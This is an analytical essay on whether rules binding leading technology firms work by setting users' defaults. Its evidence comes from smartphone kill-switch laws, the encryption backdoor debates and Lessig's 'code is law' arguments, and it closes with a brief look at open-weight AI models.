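# Rules on Leading Technology Firms and What Most Users Receive by Default

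## The argument, its premises and its terms

Laws on technology often bind only the largest makers of a product and not later, smaller or foreign ones, so anyone determined enough can get an unrestricted version elsewhere. How much that matters depends on how many people look for one and who they are. iPhone buyers, for example, get an anti-theft lock without asking for it, because Apple turns it on by default. A thief without the owner's password can neither erase the phone nor reactivate it.

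California wrote a version of this into law. Under *Section 22761* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017), a smartphone made from July 2015 onward and sold new in the state must have a lock that survives a factory reset, and must prompt the owner to enable it during setup. The owner may decline, or switch the lock off later. The law does not require the lock to be on by default, although Fortune's *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* (2014) said it did. Apple voluntarily went further than the law required, and makers indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet California's standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015).

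Phone thefts fell before California's statute took effect, so the falls are not evidence of what the statute did. In the year after Apple introduced its activation lock, iPhone thefts dropped by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to HotHardware's *Apple’s iPhone Activation Lock ‘Kill Switch’ Leads To Plummeting Smartphone Thefts*. During that year the lock came on only if the owner had turned on Find My iPhone, a tracking feature; Apple made it the default in the next version of its software. In England and Wales, the share of phone owners who suffered a theft fell from 1.7% to 1.2% between two successive annual crime surveys, the largest drop in recent years, according to the Home Office and Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016). The report considers it likely, though not certain, that the makers' new security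 features played a significant part. It also warns that such features protect a phone only if they are on, and just over half of owners reported using even a PIN or lock code. The phone case is therefore decent evidence that a feature in the leading firms' products can change what happens to a great many people, but weaker evidence about defaults as such.

The general argument starts from cases of this kind. A law that binds only the leading makers still matters, its supporters hold, mainly because it sets what most people receive without asking. That conclusion needs five premises:

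1. A rule on the leading firms changes what most users receive.
2. Most users keep what they receive.
3. The people who bypass it do not cause most of the harm.
4. The effect lasts after followers catch up with the leaders.
5. This effect outweighs the rule's other effects, such as delay, information for government and safer conduct inside the firm.

Someone can reject premise 5 and still favor the rule. A law might be worth passing because it delays a dangerous product for a year, or because it makes firms report accidents to a regulator, even if every user later moves to an unrestricted rival. That person only has to drop the word "mainly" from the argument. Rejecting any of the other premises weakens the argument more, because then the default reaches few people, affects little of the harm, or soon loses its effect, and supporters need another reason for the rule.

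### Terms

A *regulated leader* is a firm that has a large market share and is bound in practice by a rule. A rule does not bind a firm in practice if the firm can ignore it without consequence. In California, a shop that knowingly sells a phone without the required lock risks a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone, which is a real constraint on anyone who sells thousands of them. A *follower* is a later or smaller supplier of similar technology that the rule does not cover or that ignores the rule.

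The *mass-market default* is what an ordinary user receives without seeking an alternative. It may be a setting, such as the lock on an iPhone, which the owner can switch off. It may also be a built-in feature that the user cannot switch off and needs tools to remove, such as the catalytic converter that cleans a car's exhaust. The same restriction can be a setting for one person and something much closer to a built-in feature for another. California's statute lets a phone's authorized user disable the lock but requires it to hold against everyone else, including thieves.

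A *bypass* is any way of avoiding the default, and it takes two forms. *Circumvention* means using the regulated product while defeating or switching off the restriction. Jailbreaking a phone so that it runs software the maker had blocked is one example, and lawfully declining the anti-theft lock also counts. *Substitution* means moving to a product that does not carry the restriction. Someone who distrusts American encryption software, for instance, can install a foreign program instead. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, identified 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The survey counted products, not users, so it shows that people could switch but not how many do. The two forms call for different remedies because a regulated leader can repair a hole that people use for circumvention but has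 no power over a rival's product.

A *copyable bypass* is one that a skilled person makes once and everyone else can then use with little effort. Breaking the copy protection on a film is copyable, but taking the catalytic converter out of a car is not, because the next car needs the same work. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues use "darknet" for the networks and technologies through which people share digital content, from peer-to-peer file sharing to emailing keys and passwords. Through channels like these, a bypass reaches people who could not have made it themselves.

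American copyright law treats people who bypass a digital lock differently from people who supply the tools to do it. In 2010 regulators exempted jailbreaking from the general ban on breaking digital locks, but Seltzer explains that the exemption did not allow anyone to offer jailbreaking tools to others. The ban on tools targets the step that lets other people copy a bypass. Seltzer doubts that such bans achieve much, since attempts to suppress decryption keys have often spurred people to spread them more widely.

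### How much harm a default prevents

Premises 1 to 3 each correspond to a quantity, and multiplying the quantities gives a rough size for the effect:

share of harm prevented = coverage × retention × (1 − share of harm caused by people who would bypass any default)

*Coverage* is the share of all use that goes through suppliers who comply with the rule. It must be based on use before users react to the rule, because otherwise a person who leaves for a follower would lower both coverage and retention. Both non-compliance and exemptions reduce coverage. California's statute, for example, exempts phones resold secondhand and older models that their makers could not reasonably re-engineer.

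*Retention* is the share of covered use that stays under the default, without circumvention or substitution. The last factor accounts for people who would leave any default, however convenient. Where a small group of these people causes most of the harm, the harm is *concentrated*.

Suppose that compliant suppliers account for 80% of use, that 90% of that use stays under the default, and that determined bypassers cause 10% of the harm. Of every 100 units of harm, the default cannot affect the 10 that bypassers cause. Of the other 90, 72 arise in use that the rule covers, and about 65 of those arise where the default stays in place. In the formula, this is 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648, or about 65%.

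Because the factors multiply, one low factor is enough to make the result low. If coverage and retention stay the same but determined bypassers cause 90% of the harm, the result drops to about 7%. Raising coverage and retention to 100% would then bring it only to 10%, so the default's popularity hardly matters when harm is concentrated.

The arithmetic depends on several assumptions. One is that the default stops all the harm in the use that stays under it. A filter that catches half of what it should would halve the result, to about 32%. Another is that the three factors are independent, so that a person's choice of supplier is unrelated to how much harm that person does or whether they keep the default. This is often doubtful. If the people most likely to do harm move to suppliers outside the rule, coverage measured by use will overstate coverage measured by harm. If the uncovered fifth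 of use produces half of the 90 units in the example, only 45 units fall under the rule. Of these, 90% stay under the default, so the rule prevents about 40% of the harm instead of the 65% the formula predicted. The formula can also underestimate the harm prevented, if most harm comes from careless people who never change a setting.

The calculation also subtracts the determined bypassers twice, once in retention, which is measured across everybody, and again in the last factor. This hardly matters while they are few. If they make up 1% of covered use and all of them leave the default, retention among everyone else is about 91%, and the answer rises from 64.8% to 65.5%.

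The formula also fails for phone locks, because the person who does the harm is a thief, who usually cannot see whether a phone's lock is on before snatching it. Supporters of the Californian law argued, according to Fortune, that the technology had to be ubiquitous to deter thieves at all. If they were right, the locks deter almost nobody until enough phones have them on, after which they protect even the owners who switched theirs off. A simple product of shares captures neither effect. It works best where the user is also the person who might do the harm, and where one user's choice does not change another's risk.

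The formula gives the effect at only one moment, and it also leaves out alternatives. Premise 4, that the effect lasts once followers catch up, concerns what happens to coverage and retention over the following years. Premise 5 is about how the resulting effect compares with everything else the rule does.

### Why the question arises for AI

A *closed model* is an AI model that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The developer can therefore make the model refuse certain requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model for every user at once. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves, anyone can download, run and alter. A user with the right skills can train the refusals out and post the altered model for others to copy, and the original developer cannot recall those copies. The *lag*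 is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, currently a matter of months. If a law binds only the leading closed developers, a determined user can still get an unrestricted model that is slightly out of date, so the law's supporters have to explain what it would still achieve.

### The rival view

The opposing view is that a restriction people can bypass burdens honest users without stopping dangerous ones. Its clearest statements come from a long American dispute over encryption, the scrambling of messages and files so that only someone with the key can read them. Officials have repeatedly wanted makers of encrypted products to keep a way in for investigators, known as a "backdoor". Thompson (2019), in *Separating the Fact from Fiction*, a brief for the think tank New America, replies that any such scheme penalizes the overwhelming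 majority of users, while the few bad actors move to readily available products beyond the law's reach. The cryptologist Bruce Schneier, in *New Report Contends Mandatory Crypto Backdoors Would Be Futile*, reaches the same conclusion from the survey of foreign products. He argues that compulsory backdoors fail because the market is so international and switching is easy. In a press release that appears in The Intercept's *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016), he added that innocent internet users would be the most affected. Seltzer similarly complains that copy-protection law constrains industrial producers but does little to restrain pirates.

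The objections that the dangerous will leave and that the honest will suffer are separate, and either can hold without the other. The first is about the formula's last factor, and claims that harm is concentrated among the people who leave, so the default prevents little of it. The second is about a burden on users that the formula omits. Criminals as well as police may find a backdoor, for example, and everyone who keeps the weakened product carries the risk. High retention then has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the more people stay under the default, the more people bear its burden. For the phone lock that burden is close to nothing, since owners generally want their phones to be useless to thieves, but for a restriction that takes away something users value, it could be large enough to make the rule not worth having even if the default prevented a good deal of harm.

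Officials had an answer to the first objection as early as 1994. The US government was then promoting the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware with a key split between two independent agents, who would release their parts to investigators with lawful authority. Critics said that criminals would never use it. In *Don't Worry Be Happy*, Baker (1994), then chief counsel of the National Security Agency, replied that they had misunderstood the problem. Criminals could already get encryption, but they had to buy expensive equipment for every key member of a conspiracy, and few had the money or the discipline. He worried about a world in which every $80 phone had an "encrypt" button that worked with everyone else's, giving criminals protection without any effort. If banks, companies and government agencies settled on the Clipper standard, criminals would "have to build their own systems – as they do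 now", and those systems would not connect with the ones most of society used.

This is an early form of the argument about defaults, with the large difference that the scheme was voluntary. The government meant to spread it through its own purchasing and its seal of approval, without imposing a rule on firms. Baker's reasoning also suggests a second way for premise 3 to hold. Bypassers might cause little of the harm because most dangerous people are also ordinary users, who use whatever comes with the phone. His point about cost is weaker now, because it assumed that encryption required special equipment, and anyone can download a program from abroad without buying any.

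In *International Conference on Cyber Security Keynote*, the speech that Thompson's brief answers, US Attorney General William Barr (2019) defended partial success more directly. He asked his audience to choose between a world where consumers have 99% protection against cyber threats and police get 80% of the access they need, and a world with 99.5% protection and no police access. He said the numbers were only an illustration, but in choosing 80% he assumed an answer to the disputed question of how many of the people police care about would still use the product. His best evidence on this was a Mexican drug cartel that had planned the murders of police officials on WhatsApp, an ordinary consumer app. The cartel chose WhatsApp when it offered police no way in, so although the case seems to fit Baker's prediction that serious criminals would use what everybody uses, it doesn't test Schneier's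 claim about what such people do once they learn that a product has a backdoor. Schneier grants that a backdoor would still catch some criminals too careless to realize it was there. Neither side estimated how many criminals that would be, and evidence of what criminals used before a restriction can't provide the number.

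## Lawrence Lessig's case for partial control, and its limit in open code

The encryption dispute depended on how many people would leave a restricted product, and neither side had a figure. In *Code version 2.0*, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig (2006) gave a general reason to expect that most would stay. The book updates his 1999 book, which disputed the view, common among internet enthusiasts at the time, that governments could not regulate life online. He argued that software and hardware, which he calls "code", already regulate what people can do online, and that a government can change the code by pressuring whoever writes it.

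### Why firms are easier to control than users

Lessig's simplest example is the telephone network. In 1994, after changes to American phone networks made wiretapping harder, Congress required phone companies to design their networks so that police could still listen in. It could instead have lengthened prison sentences or paid for more detectives. Lessig argues that such a rule works well because there are few phone companies and officials can easily check what they have built. The government can set the punishment for disobeying high enough that companies are better off complying. Customers then receive whatever network the company provides.

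Lessig contrasts these companies with the volunteers who built much of the early internet, who had ideological reasons to resist government and were unlikely to give in to threats. As software became a business, the government gained more control over it. His main evidence is the American rules on exporting encryption. By his account, enthusiasts could still get encryption, but the rules discouraged firms such as Netscape and IBM from building it into their products. He expected internet phone companies such as Skype to obey American law as well, because a record of breaking it would make them less valuable.

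The reach of such a rule depends on how concentrated the market is. In his draft article *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) imagined a statute that would make browser manufacturers add a "kids-mode". A parent would switch it on and set a password for leaving it, and the browser would then tell every website that its user was a minor. Websites would have to refuse that browser any material harmful to minors. He thought the rule would be easy to enforce because two companies made 90% of browsers and were "too prominent to hide". But websites would admit any browser that did not send the signal, so a child who installed a smaller company's browser would look like an adult. Even if both leading companies complied fully, the rule would protect children only while they used the browser their parents had set up.

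### Locks and fences

Lessig knew that readers would object that people can always work around controls of this kind. He agreed, but argued that control can be effective without being perfect, just as a lock is useful even though burglars can pick it. He added "a fundamental principle of bovinity": "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." He thought most people were about as likely to resist small, efficient controls on the internet as cows are to resist a wire fence.

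The control Lessig had in mind was a digital identity card that would let officials trace what people did online. A government could encourage people to carry one without forcing them to. It could offer a tax break to people who file their returns with a digital ID, or make credit card companies bear the full cost of fraud on purchases made without one. As more sites asked for an ID, more people would carry one, until anyone who refused could not use much of the internet. He describes the goal as "traceability as a default". Baker had counted on similar pressure to make the Clipper Chip work.

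The lock and the fence support different premises of the argument about defaults. People fit locks to keep out thieves, who want to get in, so the lock comparison bears on whether a restriction stops the people who do harm (premise 3). A fence holds animals that aren't especially trying to leave, so it bears on whether ordinary users keep what they receive (premise 2). Lessig moves from one to the other without noting the difference. Someone could agree that most people are easy to steer and still doubt that the dangerous few are. He does say that better tracing would push "some significant range of malevolent actors" to misbehave elsewhere, but that reduces harm only if they do less of it there.

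The principle of bovinity also rests on a comparison with cattle rather than a count of users. A better illustration is Lessig's account of Google's search engine for China, which left out sites the Chinese government wanted to block and did not tell searchers. The government knew, he writes, that most people would use Google anyway because it was so good. If he is right, a restriction works better in a leading firm's product than in a poor one, because users who leave give up something they value. But this too was a judgment about what users would do, and he gives no figures to support it.

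Lessig's forecast of an internet full of identity cards had not come true by 2006. He quotes a friend who told him so while looking through an inbox full of spam, and he admits that in the first edition he explained how governments could bring the change about but not what would make them do it. Drawing on the work of the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, he concludes that a truly destructive computer attack would supply the political will. Because the identity system he described did not yet exist, the failed forecast is not evidence about whether people resist mild controls. It does show that a government may have the power to bind firms for years without using it.

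### "Regulable code is closed code"

Controlling firms achieves little if their customers can undo what the firms were told to do. Lessig addresses this in chapter 8, where he limits his claim: "Regulable code is closed code." Closed code is software that comes without its source code, the readable text that programmers write. Users can run it but cannot easily see how it works, and they need the owner's permission to alter it legally. Open code comes with its source and a license that lets anyone change it and pass on the result.

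A television is closed in this sense. American law required manufacturers to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programs by their ratings. Lessig doubted that many people would risk wrecking a television to remove the chip, and he was certain that nobody reprogrammed it to filter differently.

His example on the other side concerns France and Netscape, then one of the two big browser makers. In 1996 Netscape released version 3.0 of SSL, a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that people can, for instance, shop safely. The French government wanted to be able to read this traffic and asked Netscape to modify the protocol. Netscape had already made SSL a public standard and did not control it, but Lessig supposes that it did. Netscape could then have put a French version into its browser, but the browser's source code was open, so any programmer could have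 written a module to replace the French one. Users do not typically want a module that lets a government spy on them, so the replacement would have won.

The evidence for the story is thin. Lessig heard it from Peter Harter, formerly Netscape's lawyer, who told it at a conference in March 1999, and the contest between modules is a thought experiment. Lessig (1999) adds in *The Limits in Open Code* that if France had made its request before Netscape opened its browser's code, users would have found the change much harder to identify and disable. On this account, the same demand on the same firm could succeed one year and fail the next without any change in the law or the firm's willingness to obey.

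Open code also lets people see the restriction. Lessig imagines a Soviet order requiring every book to contain a chapter about Stalin. Readers can see the chapter and skip it. Closed code is more like a book with propaganda worked into every page, so readers cannot tell which parts the state required.

Open code makes substitution a much greater threat to a regulated leader. Users who move to a follower's product normally give something up, perhaps quality or familiarity. But if the leader's code is open, a rival can replace one module and offer the same product without the restriction, so users who switch lose nothing.

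### When a default is fragile

Lessig admits that he has "played fast and loose" with the word "user". Most people who use Firefox, an open browser, could not rewrite it. For them, changing the open operating system GNU/Linux is no easier than changing Microsoft Word. But open code has a community of developers who are able and legally free to change it, and ordinary users can install their versions. Without that community, he writes, a government could regulate open code almost as easily as closed code.

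Lessig also expects these developers to resist a change like the French one, which would weaken the security of people's payments, but he thinks they are less likely to disable virus protection or spam filters.

Together these qualifications imply that a default is fragile only when users dislike it and someone will supply a version without it, though Lessig does not say so explicitly. Many telephone customers might prefer a network that police cannot tap, but under the 1994 law no phone company could offer them one. Anyone could publish a browser without its security warnings, but few people would want it, just as few would want an iPhone without its anti-theft lock.

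Lessig's 1999 article offers a partial test for which restrictions people will dislike. A coordinating standard, such as driving on the right, makes an activity possible, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to depart from it. A regulating standard, such as a speed limit, restricts how people do the activity for some further purpose. Lessig says in the abstract that only regulating standards create a "persistent desire to evade". The test does not sort every case. A spam filter restricts what reaches people, and email works without it, yet most people want one. It may be more useful to ask who benefits. A spam filter helps the person who has it, whereas a driver who ignores the speed limit gets home sooner but puts part of the risk on other people.

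The two chapters are not fully consistent, since Lessig describes people in chapter 5 as held back by small obstacles and in chapter 8 as choosing the best module. The developers explain only part of the difference, because a module without the restriction helps only the people who install it. Had Netscape's official download contained the French version, an ordinary user would have had to learn of the problem and look for a replacement. If Lessig is right about small obstacles, most would probably not have bothered. For the rival module to win among these users, another browser maker, a company that installs software on new computers, or someone else would have had to deliver it to them as their new default.

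Lessig describes his claim about open code as relative, not absolute. A government that threatens severe enough punishments will get some compliance even from open-code developers. Openness also weakens a rule only where people have a copy they can change. Manufacturers can burn open code into hardware, where users can read it but not change it. When a company runs a program on its own servers, users never receive the program, so the company can build it from open code and still control what they get.

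Firms may also choose openness to escape a rule. In a footnote to his draft article, Lessig notes that programmers might respond to regulation by releasing their code as open code, or by publishing interfaces that make evasion simple. A leading firm that opposes a restriction could ship it as the law requires while giving everyone else the means to remove it.

### Products built to avoid the law

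People can also bypass a rule with software that isn't based on the leader's code. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the legal scholar Tim Wu studies programmers who write new products to get around a law. He compares them to tax lawyers, who cannot rewrite the tax code but look for gaps between its goals and what it actually covers. People who dislike a law can try to change it, through lobbying or lawsuits, or try to avoid it. Changing a law usually takes organization, because everyone gains from the change whether or not they helped. Avoidance benefits the person who does it, so large numbers of people can do it without organizing. Wu concludes that compliance depends on how hard the law is to avoid as well as on the punishment, and software can make avoidance easier.

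His example is file-sharing programs such as KaZaA, which let people copy songs from one another's computers and exploited two weaknesses in copyright law. First, the law had long relied on gatekeepers, the relatively few businesses able to distribute works on a mass scale. File-sharing networks bypassed these businesses, so enforcement meant pursuing many individual users. Second, copyright lacked moral support where it was most vulnerable. Studies had found that people were generally untroubled by copying at home for no profit, and the programs' designers made file sharing feel more like that than like stealing from a record store.

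A law that binds only leading firms is also a gatekeeper law. It has the first weakness wherever a product can reach users without going through those firms, and the second if people see nothing wrong with evading it. Wu thinks few areas of law are as exposed as copyright, and he points out that the wave of evasion in the early 2000s left the vast majority of laws unaffected. His argument limits Lessig's without overturning it. It also broadens the conditions under which a default is fragile, because whoever supplies the unrestricted version does not need the leader's code and may be building something quite different.

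Wu's account even gives Lessig some support. The file sharers, who were mostly young and good with computers, depended on regular customers, whose payments gave artists a reason to make more music. So in 2003 partial control still worked on most people, even though free copies were available to download. But Wu calls this the "current" position. It rested on a divide between people who were comfortable with the software and those who weren't, and easier software could narrow that divide.

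### How software holds and how it fails

In *Regulation by Software* (2005), James Grimmelmann accepts that software regulates people but thinks Lessig was wrong to treat it as a kind of architecture. A program, like a wall, acts without human judgment and prevents conduct instead of punishing it afterwards. But a program can apply almost any rule that a programmer can describe precisely, and it costs almost nothing to copy.

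A default is more likely to last because users cannot easily undo a programmer's choice and may not realize that anyone made one. Most streaming media players of the time, for example, would not let people save what they were watching. Their makers chose this deliberately, usually to benefit copyright holders, but a user could easily assume that players simply worked that way. Software rules are also hard to ignore, because a program applies them every time. A legal rule has no effect until somebody goes to court, so people often disregard it by mutual consent.

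Lessig himself raises a political problem with this kind of retention. When a government acts through code, people may not know that the government is responsible, so they cannot punish it at an election. If a default lasts because nobody has noticed it, its survival doesn't show that people accept it.

Grimmelmann also finds that software fails more suddenly than other regulators. Changing a single bit can make a working program useless, and hackers can exploit the same flexibility that programmers have. He notes that a hacker can make a program destroy itself but can't do that to a highway. Partly for these reasons, he considers software a good way to run online markets but a troubled way to prevent copying.

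His point about fragility is a problem for Lessig's comparison with locks. A burglar who picks one lock must start again at the next house, but other people can often copy a hack. A high retention rate today is therefore weak evidence about next year's rate.

### People who have already left

In a 2008 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Tim Lee in effect accuses Lessig of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Many of the book's examples of control through code come from places such as AOL and text-based virtual worlds, whose owners could set detailed rules. But people joined these services voluntarily, and those who disliked the rules generally moved elsewhere instead of making trouble. Lee argues that the owners' control was easy because a wider internet existed where nobody had such control. Customers react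 differently when an internet provider tries to control what they do. He cites the resistance that Comcast had met and says that such efforts bring limited and short-term control at best. The follow-up post, Technology Liberation Front's *Code Law and Spontaneous Order* (2008), accepts that code may be law, but "a much more limited kind of law" than many people think.

The charge of fallacy misses the argument in chapter 5, which depends on companies' fear of punishment and would work even if the internet were nothing like AOL. But Lee identifies a mistake that anyone measuring retention could make. If the people who dislike a platform's restriction have already left, a survey of those who remain will overstate how well the restriction would hold if a law imposed it everywhere. Under such a law, discontented users could not escape by moving from one leader to another, so they would have to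 put up with the restriction, defeat it or find a follower. Lessig would expect most of them to put up with it, and Lee would not. The Comcast case doesn't show who is right because Lee does not say how many customers resisted.

### What survives

These replies do not refute the claim that governments can bind firms that sell software. But how people then use the firms' products is less certain than the remark about cattle implies. A restriction should hold among ordinary users if they do not mind it, or if nobody offers them a comparable product without it. Where people resent the restriction and others can copy or replace the product, partial control may still work for a time, but Lessig gives no reason to expect it to last. He also does not show whether the people who leave are the ones who do the harm, so his argument supports premises 1 and 2 far more than premise 3.

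In 2006 Lessig endorsed the limit set by open code as a check on government, while insisting that governments still had a role. He later came to fear the same limit in AI. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* reports him as saying that open-weight models "create a unique kind of risk", like a bomb given away with no sure way to defuse it. He also wrote about the subject in The Economist, and Berkman Klein Center's *Not All AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes his view that at some point the risk of misuse "is clearly too great".

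Lessig told Transformer that believing in GNU/Linux did not commit him to opening every risk to the world, but he acknowledged that open models might be the only way for the developing world to get access to AI. His proposed remedies included off switches on the chips that run dangerous models and techniques to stop users from removing a model's safeguards. Either would make an open model somewhat more like the V-chip, which people could own but not easily change. He said neither remedy existed at the time of the interview.

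## How much of a market a rule on its leaders reaches

Lessig explained why a government can make a few large firms obey. Premise 1 also requires that most users get the product from a firm that follows the rule, because otherwise the rule doesn't change what most of them receive. A law's text usually covers sales in one state or country, but its actual reach can be much wider or narrower.

### How a rule spreads

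The reach of a rule on leading firms depends first on their market share. Under the browser law Lessig imagined, nearly every browser would have a kids-mode if just two companies obeyed. A rule on the leaders reaches little of a market that is divided among many small suppliers, or where suppliers ignore the rule, as some adult websites have ignored age-check laws.

A legislature can reach more of the market by choosing carefully whom to bind. California's bill on phone locks, SB 962, let either the "manufacturer or operating system provider" supply the lock, according to the California Senate's *SB962 Senate Floor Analyses* (2014). Dozens of companies sold phones that ran Google's Android, so if Google built in a lock, even small manufacturers could comply without designing their own.

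A rule can also spread because making a separate version of a product for each place costs money. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers could not afford to give up so large a market. Once a firm had paid to meet the strict standard, it had a reason to favor that standard elsewhere, since its rivals would then have to pay too.

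In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), law professor Anu Bradford distinguishes firms that choose to follow a European Union rule worldwide from governments that copy the rule into their own law. For firms to follow it worldwide, the EU market must be too valuable to leave, and its regulators must be able to enforce a rule stricter than those elsewhere. The rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers, and a firm must find it cheaper or easier to make one version than several.

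That last condition often fails for software. A carmaker that builds two kinds of engine needs two sets of parts, but a software company can change a setting according to the user's country. Google made a separate, censored version of its search engine for China. When an EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU but not in the United States. Both companies would have lost something by applying the rule everywhere. The spread of a software rule therefore depends more on how much the company objects to it than on engineering. If a company loses nothing from a restriction, or its customers like it, the company has little reason to make a second version.

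Followers may also imitate a leader when the law doesn't require it. Phone makers and AI developers have a reason to copy a safeguard that customers value. If the safeguard annoys customers, followers have a reason to leave it out, because a product without it can win sales. A follower can also imitate the leader only in part, by adding the feature but leaving it switched off.

### How the phone lock became standard

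Thefts of Apple products in New York City rose 40% in 2012, according to MacRumors' *New York Attorney General Presses Apple and Google on Smartphone Thefts* (2013), and a national database of stolen phones had reportedly made little difference. In May 2013 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote to several phone makers to ask what they were doing about the thefts. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, had already pressed Apple for a "kill switch" that would disable a stolen phone, and said he was "underwhelmed" by the company's response.

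Apple demonstrated its answer, Activation Lock, at its developer conference in June. After Apple and Samsung showed him their systems, Gascón called both "clear improvements", according to PhoneArena's *San Francisco DA happy with anti-theft initiatives from Apple and Samsung*.

The lock reached iPhones in September 2013 as an option, and PYMNTS reports that Apple made it the default in September 2014 with iOS 8. Other companies soon copied the feature but were slower to make it the default. According to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, Samsung added a lock to its Galaxy S5 in April 2014, and Google made one a standard feature of the next major version of Android. ITPro's *Smartphone kill switches cut phone theft rates in London* described Google's lock as opt-in and Samsung's as optional, and campaigners were still asking every maker to turn the lock on by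 default, as Apple had.

According to Fortune, a 2014 Minnesota law required phones to have a kill switch but not to have it turned on. A first version of California's bill failed, but Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 962 in August 2014. The California law took effect in July 2015 and went a little further than Minnesota's by requiring a prompt during setup.

Anti-theft protection spread in all three ways. Apple had a large market share, Samsung and Google imitated it, and makers expected most phones sold in the United States to meet California's standard. Although a maker could have shown the setup prompt only to Californians at almost no cost, nobody gained anything by making phones sold in the other 49 states easier to steal.

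Imitation was slow to reach users, however. Three weeks before the California law took effect, Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) said that Android users were "still waiting for the technology". The law also applied only to newly made phones, so its coverage could grow only as people replaced their old ones.

### What the theft figures can show

The best evidence that the lock reduced theft compares iPhones with Samsung phones. In June 2014 Schneiderman published figures showing that in San Francisco thefts of iPhones had fallen by 38% since Apple introduced the lock, while thefts of Samsung phones had risen by 12%. A general fall in crime or better policing in the city should have reduced thefts of both brands, so the difference suggests that the lock reduced iPhone thefts.

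It also suggests that some thieves switched brands. Fortune's *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* (2014) criticized the report for giving percentages without the number of thefts. A 12% rise in Samsung thefts could be a handful of phones or enough to offset much of the fall in iPhone thefts.

Later figures help with this. Thefts of all smartphones in San Francisco fell by 27% from January 2013 to December 2014, against 40% for iPhones, according to The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015). What happened to the other phones depends on how many of the stolen phones were iPhones to begin with:

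| iPhones' share of thefts at the start | Change in thefts of other phones |
|---|---|
| 50% | down 14% |
| 67.5% | none |
| 75% | up 12% |

In the last case, for every 100 original thefts, iPhone thefts fell by 30 and thefts of other brands rose by 3. Whichever row is right, total thefts fell by more than a quarter, so switching between brands did not cancel the gain. The figures cannot rule out that thieves moved to other kinds of property.

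New York's overall drop over the same two years was 16%, again smaller than the drop for iPhones. The starting date of both cities' figures does not match the release of Apple's lock, which came two-thirds of the way through 2013.

Nationally, Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took about 3.1 million phones in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a fall of about a third. The magazine warned, in an article that Fox News reprinted, that slight differences in method between the two surveys could account for some of the drop. The 2013 figure was also nearly double the 2012 figure, so part of the drop may have been a return from an unusually bad year. Thefts in 2014 were still above their 2012 level.

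All these figures predate California's law. When the law took effect, *California's Smartphone Kill-Switch Law Now in Effect* (Weiss, 2015) reported that thefts were expected to "continue a downward trend".

The figures are also weak evidence of the default's effect. San Francisco's 38% fall came while the lock was still optional, and the later figure of 40% includes only about three months in which the lock was on by default. The two percentages cover different periods, so they don't show that the default added nothing, but most of the measured fall apparently came while users still had to turn the lock on.

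That is odd if the effect of a lock depends on each owner's settings. In a survey that Consumer Reports (2014) published before Apple changed the default, 34% of respondents had taken none of the listed phone security measures. Thieves may leave all iPhones alone because they cannot tell which ones have a lock. If so, turning the lock on by default mattered less for iPhones, since many owners had already turned it on, than it would have for a brand whose owners seldom did.

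### Whether the firms would have acted anyway

Even if the law came too late to cause the fall, the threat of a law might have led Apple to add the lock. The order of events gives this some support, since prosecutors complained before Apple showed the lock, and Apple turned it on by default a few weeks after Brown signed the California bill.

The timing makes it less clear that the threat of a law led Apple to act. Apple demonstrated Activation Lock about a month after Schneiderman's letter, which is little time to design and test a feature for every iPhone, so work on it had probably begun earlier. Gascón had complained before the letter, but no law was close then. Apple had also probably settled most of iOS 8, which turned the lock on by default, well before the governor signed the bill, although it had known for months that the legislature was considering one.

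Apple also did more than either state required. A firm that acts only to satisfy a law, or to head one off, would normally stop at the minimum. Apple had its own reasons to go further, since a phone that thieves avoid is a better phone to own. Pressure from officials may still have led Apple to treat theft as its own problem sooner than it otherwise would have.

The case for needing a law is stronger for wireless carriers, which stand between phone makers and their customers. Carriers rejected a proposal for a kill switch, according to Long Island Exchange's *Joint statement released from A.G. Schneiderman and D.A. Gascón*. The two prosecutors mentioned reports that the carriers were protecting their profits, and called for an "opt-out kill switch" across the industry. A phone maker that depends on carriers to sell its phones may be unable to add a feature they oppose. A legal requirement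 would overcome their opposition, because carriers could not sell the phone in California without the kill switch.

So the law probably changed little for Apple and more for the firms trailing it, though how much is hard to measure. The natural test would compare thefts in California with thefts in states that had no such law, but makers sold much the same phones everywhere, so those states don't show what would have happened without it.

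The case is good evidence that a leader's choice can reach most of a market within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that a rule on the leader produces that choice, because the leader here wanted the feature. A law that took away something the firm or its customers valued would be a harder test.

### How stolen phones kept their value

The early gains did not last in London. In February 2015 Mayor Boris Johnson announced that the monthly number of stolen phones had halved since September 2013, which meant 20,000 fewer victims a year and implies that about 20,000 a year remained. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) gives 81,439 phone thefts and robberies for 2024. Counts vary with the offenses they include, and The National's *Tech giants given police deadline* (2026) gives 70,262 for the same year. Even the lower figure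 is more than three times what Johnson's numbers imply for 2015, and by 2024 the iPhone's lock had been on by default for a decade.

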